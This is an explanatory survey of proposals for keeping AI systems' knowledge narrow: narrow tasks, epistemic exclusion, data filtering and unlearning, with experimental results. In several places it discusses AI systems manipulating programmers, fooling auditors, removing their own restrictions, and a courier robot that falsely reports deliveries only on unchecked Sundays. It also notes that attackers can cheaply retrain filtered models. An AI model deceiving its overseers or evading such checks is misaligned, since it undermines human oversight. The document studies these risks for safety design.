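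The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* also proposes restricting abilities rather than particular kinds of knowledge. It argues that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy are highly risky, and that nobody should build them until we can guarantee they are secure. In the meantime, it recommends "Tool AI", which offers the benefits of AI without combining all three traits. A highly intelligent system built for a single task can qualify, regardless of what it knows.

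*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes another way to confine a system to its task. Developers use human feedback to train an agent for one domain and also train it to halt when it meets a situation too unlike its training. This reduces the danger that the agent will apply what it has learned in harmful ways elsewhere. The method doesn't remove any of the agent's knowledge, and the agent is useful only in its own domain.

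### When a narrow task needs broad knowledge

A task can look narrow and still require knowledge of almost everything. Drexler gives the example of machine translation, which only turns text into other text. Perfect translation would require an understanding of human motives, cultural references, sport and many technical subjects. He concludes that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge, and that broad knowledge is harmless in itself when the system applies it to such a limited task. In terms of value equivalence, a translator must get a huge number of functions right even though it has one kind of output, because people write about everything.

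Drexler also argues that narrow tasks can keep unnecessary abilities out of an AI system. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers have removed everything that doesn't make it faster. Likewise, if computation is expensive, optimising a system for one task should remove abilities that the task doesn't use. Developers could strengthen this effect by penalising computation more than its price justifies.

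Keeping an AI system's tasks narrow works only if one task has to justify the system's whole cost. A general model spreads its cost over many tasks, so an ability that is useless for translation may be useful enough in other tasks to justify its cost. Shared data also favours general models, because one round of exploration can provide data for many tasks. The leading AI systems today are general models that have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and people use the same model to translate, program and plan.

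Drexler answers the problem of competition by proposing that many specialised services could together cover every task. AI systems would help develop new services on demand, so customers wouldn't need a single general agent. This would preserve the usefulness of general AI, but developers would have to make sure the services didn't become dangerous in combination.

### Systems that don't model minds

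Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* proposes restricting an AI's knowledge directly. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out commands. A behaviourist genie is allowed to know everything about materials and machines, but to model minds only in ways its designers have approved. Arbital compares it to behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who avoided talking about people's inner lives.

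One aim is to stop the system from manipulating its programmers. According to the article, narrow tasks alone are unlikely to achieve this. Designers would also need either a way to detect every attempt to model a mind or a system whose abilities they had carefully limited from the start. Detection would have to cover anything that people affect, including traffic, prices and whether a parcel is still on the doorstep. People could instead approve each new subject before the system models it, but they couldn't keep up if it proposed one every second.

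Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, considers the general problem of making an AI that doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. At the time, nobody had investigated how to do this so that the AI itself would preserve the restriction. The main difficulty is that facts are connected. For instance, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111.

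The parcel example has the same problem. Suppose the robot must accurately predict how often the parcel is delivered and how often it returns to the depot, but must not know how often the neighbour takes it. These are the only three outcomes, so the robot can calculate the third probability from the first two. It can avoid knowing the third only by predicting the others less accurately. Yudkowsky suggests that this compromise might be good enough in practice, since the purpose is to prevent particular dangers rather than to achieve total ignorance.

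A capable system might also undo the restriction. A speculative forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, describes a hypothetical system that notices a block in its own thinking and removes it to check whether an enemy put it there. This is only one imagined case, but it illustrates why a restriction on knowledge may depend on the system's goals as well as its design.

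A commenter on the behaviourist proposal raised two broader objections. The first was that people would be very unlikely to give up so much usefulness for safety. The second was that the restriction wouldn't make the problem much easier, because a system that is safe only until it starts thinking about people probably has a flaw that will cause trouble in other ways. This second objection is weaker if the restriction serves as a backup, because a backup is useful when something else has gone wrong.

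### Audits, bugs and human models

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give more specific reasons to keep knowledge of people out of a system. One is that people can then check the system's work more reliably. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network, and half of its possible designs are good. Auditors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, so 90% of approved designs are good. If the system knows what auditors look for and can get 60% of the bad designs past them, only 60% of approved designs are good.

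Even if the system knows nothing about people, developers who keep modifying it until a design passes may still end up selecting one that fools the auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

Narrow tasks also make programming errors less dangerous. A system that accidentally pursues the opposite of its intended goal would probably do less damage if the goal concerned puzzles than if it concerned human welfare. A good model of people's mistakes would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing or break through security.

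Kumar and Garrabrant recommend choosing both tasks and data to limit what an AI learns. An AI that learns in virtual worlds is much less likely to develop models of people than one that learns from human text and video. But they don't claim that narrow tasks guarantee an AI will learn nothing about people. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, and a transport network has to suit its passengers, so its design depends on facts about them.

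They also admit that it isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. Someone would have to turn a vague human need into a precise task without the system's help, and precise specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. Even with a perfect theorem prover, we would still have to work out how to use its theorems to make the future better. For some work, modelling people may be the best way to perform well.

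Keeping a system ignorant of people can also make it harder to supervise. If people judge how a system reasons, and not just its results, their feedback contains information about how they think, and a system that learns from this feedback will learn some of that information. Developers may therefore have to choose between supervising a system more closely and keeping it ignorant of its supervisors.

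### An AI for science and engineering

Hubinger describes a proposal called STEM AI, which restricts a system to abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use tools that inspect the system's internal workings to make sure it doesn't model people or think about anything outside these problems, so the proposal doesn't rely on narrow tasks alone to limit knowledge. But a system that thinks only about permitted problems might still create another system that isn't limited in this way.

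STEM AI could still be very useful. Hubinger mentions protein folding and nanotechnology, and suggests that the economic benefits of such work could exceed those of any other advanced AI. But a system that must not think about people can't help make other AI systems safe for them. It might even increase the risk if its inventions made powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Developers could try to direct it towards technologies that might help with safety, such as computer emulation of human brains, though Hubinger is unsure whether this would work.

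### Why safety may require accurate models

Ignorance can cause accidents. Suppose the courier robot can take the pavement or cut through a schoolyard, and its tasks depend only on arrival times. If a collision wouldn't delay it, a model can predict both arrival times correctly while assigning any probability to a collision with a child. A penalty for collisions wouldn't be enough to make the robot choose safely, because it would also have to learn how likely collisions are.

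A robot that works near people therefore needs some knowledge of them. Its designers might let it predict where people will walk but not what they will believe. These predictions are hard to separate because where people walk depends partly on what they believe and want.

A commenter on *Task-directed AGI* similarly doubted that a system could follow an instruction to do no harm without predicting what its user would consider harmful. Another participant replied that the system could avoid all unnecessary effects and report any large effects it expected, so that people could decide whether they were acceptable. This approach requires less knowledge of human values, but the system still needs an accurate model of whatever its actions might affect.

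Richens and colleagues list several safety methods that depend on an accurate model of an agent and its environment. Developers could use such a model to check plans before the agent carries them out, to let it explore safely, or to predict how people will respond. But agents may become capable faster than we can build accurate models of their environments, so Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from the agent's own choices. Their theorem guarantees a more accurate model when the agent can handle longer goals. They expect problems such as reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers intended) to become important for these agents too.

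Keeping tasks narrow would make it harder to extract an accurate world model from an agent. A myopic agent's choices needn't reveal such a model, so its overseers would have to get one elsewhere. Even for more capable agents, there are no practical extraction methods yet for complex environments.

A separate system could instead hold the accurate model of people. Drexler suggests training models on news, history, fiction and law to predict what people would approve of, and using them to flag objectionable plans by other systems. These are human models of the kind that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about, although they would evaluate plans rather than make them. The designers would also have to keep the planning system from learning how these models evaluate plans. If it could learn from enough of their evaluations, it would acquire the knowledge that the designers had tried to withhold.

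Other proposals allow an AI system broad knowledge but don't let it act as an agent. Richens and colleagues mention passive oracles, which are essentially world models, as a way to avoid the dangers of agents. One example is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. In a related proposal that Hubinger calls microscope AI, developers train a system to make predictions, study its internal workings to find out what it has learned, and then make decisions themselves.

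Hubinger questions whether we can separate prediction from planning so neatly. If people can ask a model which action would be best for a given purpose, it probably has to optimise in some way to answer. A pure predictor would have to refuse such questions or have a safe way of handling them. Refusal might not be enough if people could still ask what each action leads to, because they could use accurate answers to work out the best plan for any purpose themselves.

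## Whether narrow tasks keep the learned model narrow

Giving an AI system narrow tasks keeps it ignorant only if it learns little more than those tasks require. The theorems about value equivalence and capable agents set a minimum on what an agent must know but no maximum, so something other than the task must determine whether the agent learns an accurate model or an inaccurate one that works equally well for the task.

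In the parcel example, a robot that needs only the correct expected value of v can use any model on the line from t = 0 to t = 0.8, including the true one at t = 0.2. A robot that fits its model to a long record of past deliveries by maximum likelihood will end up near t = 0.2. A robot that starts with a guess of ⅓ for each outcome and changes only what the task requires will stay at t = ⅓, as in the P-learning example. Both robots do the task equally well, but only the first robot's model gives approximately the right probability that the neighbour takes the parcel.

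### Position goals and knowledge of velocity

Letcher and colleagues trained agents on a few goals in two simulated control problems. They then used P-learning to extract a model from each agent's Q-values, and used that model to plan for different goals. In Reacher, the agent moves an arm with two joints. In MountainCar, it drives a car whose engine is too weak to climb out of a valley without rocking back and forth. The agents had no explicit model, and they earned a reward only when they came close to a goal, which ended the episode.

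| | Reacher | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|
| State to predict | Two joint angles and their velocities | Position and velocity |
| Training goals | Four fingertip positions | Four positions of the car |
| Training experience | 10 million steps | 5 million steps |
| Error of the extracted model | 0.00012 | 0.0067 |
| New goals | A fingertip position twice as far out, a pair of joint angles, a pair of joint velocities | A set speed, a slow climb to the top, the nearer of two positions |

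The errors are normalised mean squared errors. Policies planned entirely inside the Reacher model were close to optimal in the real environment for all three new goals, including the velocity goals. The MountainCar model also supported plans for its new goals. Letcher and colleagues then trained a second MountainCar agent on four velocity goals. The model they extracted from this agent had an error of 0.0072. The two MountainCar models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth.

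An agent with these goals can't value positions correctly without taking velocity into account. Suppose the arm reaches a goal in 10 steps if it is already swinging towards it, but in 40 steps if it is swinging away. With γ = 0.99, the first situation is worth about 0.91 and the second about 0.68, even if the joint angles are the same. Letcher and colleagues suggest, as an informal hypothesis, that agents trained on goals about a few variables tend to learn accurate dynamics for all the variables that depend on one another. These wouldn't include the colour of the billboard across the street from the courier's customer, because it never affects a delivery.

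The Reacher agent may also have trained on more than four goals, because it used hindsight experience replay, which in its standard form treats positions the agent reached as if they had been its goals.

### What the extraction method contributed

Both environments are deterministic, which makes extraction much easier, because one suitable reward is enough in a finite deterministic environment. With random outcomes, the same four goals would leave much more undetermined. In Four Rooms, the researchers used 20 goals once some moves had random destinations.

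The extraction method also used information that the agent's values don't contain. It used the exact reward functions, and in Reacher it had to predict only the angles and velocities, because the fingertip's position can be calculated from the angles and the arm's known geometry.

The network that represented the extracted model also had a helpful bias. It predicts the next state as the current state plus a correction that starts close to zero, so before any training it predicts little change in one step. This is nearly right in MountainCar, where the car's position has a range of 1.8 and changes by at most 0.07 per step. If Letcher and colleagues divide the squared error by the variance of the next state, as is usual, a model in which the car never moves would have an error of about 0.006 for position, which is no worse than the extracted model's 0.0067. But no plan could succeed in a model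 without movement, so the successful plans are better evidence of knowledge than the error is.

The similarity of the two MountainCar models is also hard to interpret. They are so much closer to each other than to the truth that they must share nearly all of their error. That error probably comes from something both runs had in common, such as the extraction network or the learning algorithm.

Even the success with velocity goals in Reacher depended partly on extrapolation. The extraction method sampled joint velocities between −1 and 1, but the goal was a velocity of 2 for both joints.

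But the extraction method can't explain everything. Letcher and colleagues repeated the Reacher experiment with 42 sizes of Q-network, using the same extraction method for each. Agents that earned more reward on their training goals almost always yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. A bias in the extraction method would have helped all 42 equally, so the differences must come from the agents' values.

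The Reacher model was very accurate even though the agent's Q-values were not (their normalised error was 0.57). This is possible because P-learning needs Q-values that are consistent with one another, which is easier to achieve than correct ones. If every Q-value is too high by 0.2, one side of the Bellman equation rises by 0.2 and the other by 0.99 × 0.2. Except at the end of an episode, the true dynamics then violate the equation by only 0.002.

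### One coordinate for each independent target

In a different kind of experiment, what a model learned closely matched what its targets required. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained models in the style of DreamerV3, an agent that compresses each image into an internal code and makes predictions from it. Each image depended on four slowly changing coordinates and a much more conspicuous distraction. A linear formula could recover the four coordinates from the image fairly well (R² of about 0.85), so the information was available.

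The model had to reconstruct the images and also predict between one and four targets, each a different weighted sum of the coordinates. Vakalis then froze the model and found that a linear formula could recover as many coordinates from its code as there were independent targets. Giving a single target more weight in the loss didn't add a second coordinate, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect.

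The same pattern appeared on average when the targets were values the model had to predict. The R² for all four coordinates together rose from 0.11 with one target to 0.27 with two, 0.47 with three and 0.55 with four. This resembles the counting of models in value equivalence, where each independent function removes one free number from each row of the transition table.

The match disappeared in another environment, where each observation showed all four coordinates clearly. The model learned all four just by learning to reconstruct its observations, whether it also had to predict many values, one value or none. Giving it a single narrow reward would therefore not have prevented it from learning any of the four coordinates.

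Vakalis also found a model that failed to learn information contained in its training data. A hidden coefficient in the environment determined how strongly one observed quantity depended on its previous value. A simple formula could estimate the coefficient from the recorded sequence with an R² of 0.81, but neither linear formulas nor small neural networks could recover it from the model's internal state. The model's task was to predict what came next, and knowing the coefficient would have reduced its loss by only about 0.3%.

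When Vakalis made the coefficient an additional target, one run learned to predict it with an R² of 0.78. Another run only memorised its training examples until Vakalis gave the target ten times as much weight. The analysis was exploratory and covered a single environment. Failing to read the coefficient from the model also doesn't prove that the model had no information about it.

### Why the two studies disagree less than they seem to

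Both sets of results make sense if a system tends to learn whatever noticeably lowers its total training loss. The reward is only one source of that loss. In Reacher, knowing the velocity helps to predict when the arm will arrive. In Vakalis's first environment, the distraction dominated the reconstruction loss, so encoding the four coordinates did little to lower the total loss unless a target depended on them. When the coordinates were easy to see, the reconstruction loss alone was enough to make the model encode them.

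The studies also use different kinds of targets. Each of Vakalis's targets is a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates, so it reveals only one combination of them. The value of a Reacher goal is a complicated function of the angles and velocities, and it reveals different combinations of them in different states. Four Reacher goals can therefore require much more knowledge than four weighted sums.

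The Reacher agent also had an easier problem because it received the angles and velocities as numbers, while Vakalis's models had to extract the coordinates from an image. Finally, Letcher and colleagues recovered how the state changes, whereas Vakalis tested only whether the code contained each coordinate, which doesn't show that the model predicts the coordinate's changes well.

### Language models and filtered data

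Large language models are unlikely to have narrow knowledge. Developers first train them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and almost any fact about people or the world helps with some of those predictions. If a developer later trains such a model only to schedule deliveries, its behaviour becomes narrower, but it probably keeps most of what it has already learned. To prevent a model from knowing about a subject, developers can filter related text out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge afterwards (called unlearning).

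Filtering training data works well on models that nobody retrains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and withheld text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The resulting models did no better than chance on one of two tests of the withheld knowledge, and they apparently lost no ability in other subjects.

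Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, so they lost less useful text. With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

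A model can still learn something about a removed subject from the rest of its data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained small models on children's stories and left out certain topics. A model trained without the stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as a model trained on all the topics did 65% of the way through its training. Children's stories have a lot in common, so filtering is probably less effective on them than on more varied data.

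In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found much less transfer between viral families in models that predict protein sequences instead of text. When they removed only some families from the training data, performance fell mainly for those families.

In all three studies that varied model size, the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. The gap can widen even while filtered models improve. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation with laboratory results by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones. A designer who wants to limit what a system knows should therefore look at its absolute performance as well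 as the gap.

Filters also make mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on English and Spanish stories while trying to keep them from learning Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories slipped past the filter. It worked better to confine what the model learned from labelled Spanish text to a dedicated part of the network, then delete that part after training. During training, unlabelled Spanish text also tended to affect mainly that part.

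### How long the ignorance lasts

Researchers usually test whether a model's ignorance of a subject lasts by training it further on that subject and measuring how quickly it catches up with a model trained on unfiltered data. If it catches up almost at once, it had probably kept most of the knowledge.

By this test, filtering lasts longer than most unlearning. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, a leading method that disrupts the network's internal response to a subject, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to recover, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered data. Rathi and Radford found that undoing RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than undoing token removal and 1.5 times fewer than undoing document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about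 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training.

But an attacker can overcome this resistance cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a training run like O'Brien and colleagues' would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. They restored the lost performance of their own largest protein model for less than $80. Filtering therefore offers weak protection once other people have a copy of the model and the missing data. It is more useful when a system might acquire the knowledge by accident or when the missing data are hard to obtain.

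Harmless training can also undo unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models showed no more knowledge of these threats than before, but circuit breaking, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, rapidly stopped working. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a range of unlearning methods. Training on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics brought back some of the knowledge, and training on the unlearned subject brought back more.

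Some unlearning methods are more durable. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget five topics and then retrained it on the forgotten questions from two of them. On the other three topics, the model answered 5% of questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 15% after 1,000. This is a good result, but the retraining was much lighter than in O'Brien and colleagues' tests and didn't include the three test topics.

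Filtered models can also regain some ability from data that the filter allowed. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins. Its correlation with the results for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without this training. An unfiltered model trained on the same data still had a correlation 0.091 higher.

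### What a designer would have to restrict

Suppose the courier company doesn't want its robot to know that the dispatcher checks the doorbell camera every day except Sunday. Giving the robot only delivery tasks would not be enough, because if it also learns to predict the dispatcher's messages, it might notice that she never asks about Sunday's deliveries. The company would have to consider everything the robot learns to predict.

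The reward can reveal the schedule. If the company penalises the robot whenever the dispatcher catches it falsely reporting a delivery, and a false report otherwise saves effort, the robot earns the most reward by lying only on Sundays, when nobody checks. The robot then has a reason to learn the schedule, which the company wants to hide. The company could avoid this by penalising false reports equally often every day, but then somebody would have to check on Sundays during training.

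The restrictions would also have to continue after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer. A robot with no stored knowledge of the schedule could likewise use an email that mentions it. The company would therefore have to control what the robot can read, search for and remember, as well as any later training.

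### What a designer would have to measure

Narrow tasks don't guarantee that the robot won't learn the dispatcher's schedule, so the company would have to test whether it has. An overall score could mislead, because a robot that always predicts that the dispatcher will check the camera is right six days out of seven (86% of the time) without having learned anything about her schedule. The test has to compare the robot's predictions for Sundays with those for other days. It should also include a second robot that has learned the schedule, to confirm that the test can detect this knowledge.

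The robot might know the schedule without showing it in its answers, so the company should also measure how quickly the robot learns it. Roland and colleagues give every model the same small amount of training on the missing subject, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, and record its best performance. The company could likewise train this robot, and one that has never had access to the schedule, on a few weeks of camera records. If this robot learns the pattern from fewer weeks of records, it probably knew something already. Training it on some of the missing facts and testing it on others, as in *Unlearning That Lasts*, would help show whether the training revived old knowledge or taught the robot something new.

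The company would have to repeat these tests for each newly trained robot, even if it changed nothing in the design. In one of Vakalis's experiments, 20 independent training runs used the same architecture, data and training schedule, but the model learned a hidden quantity well enough to pass the detection threshold in nine of them.
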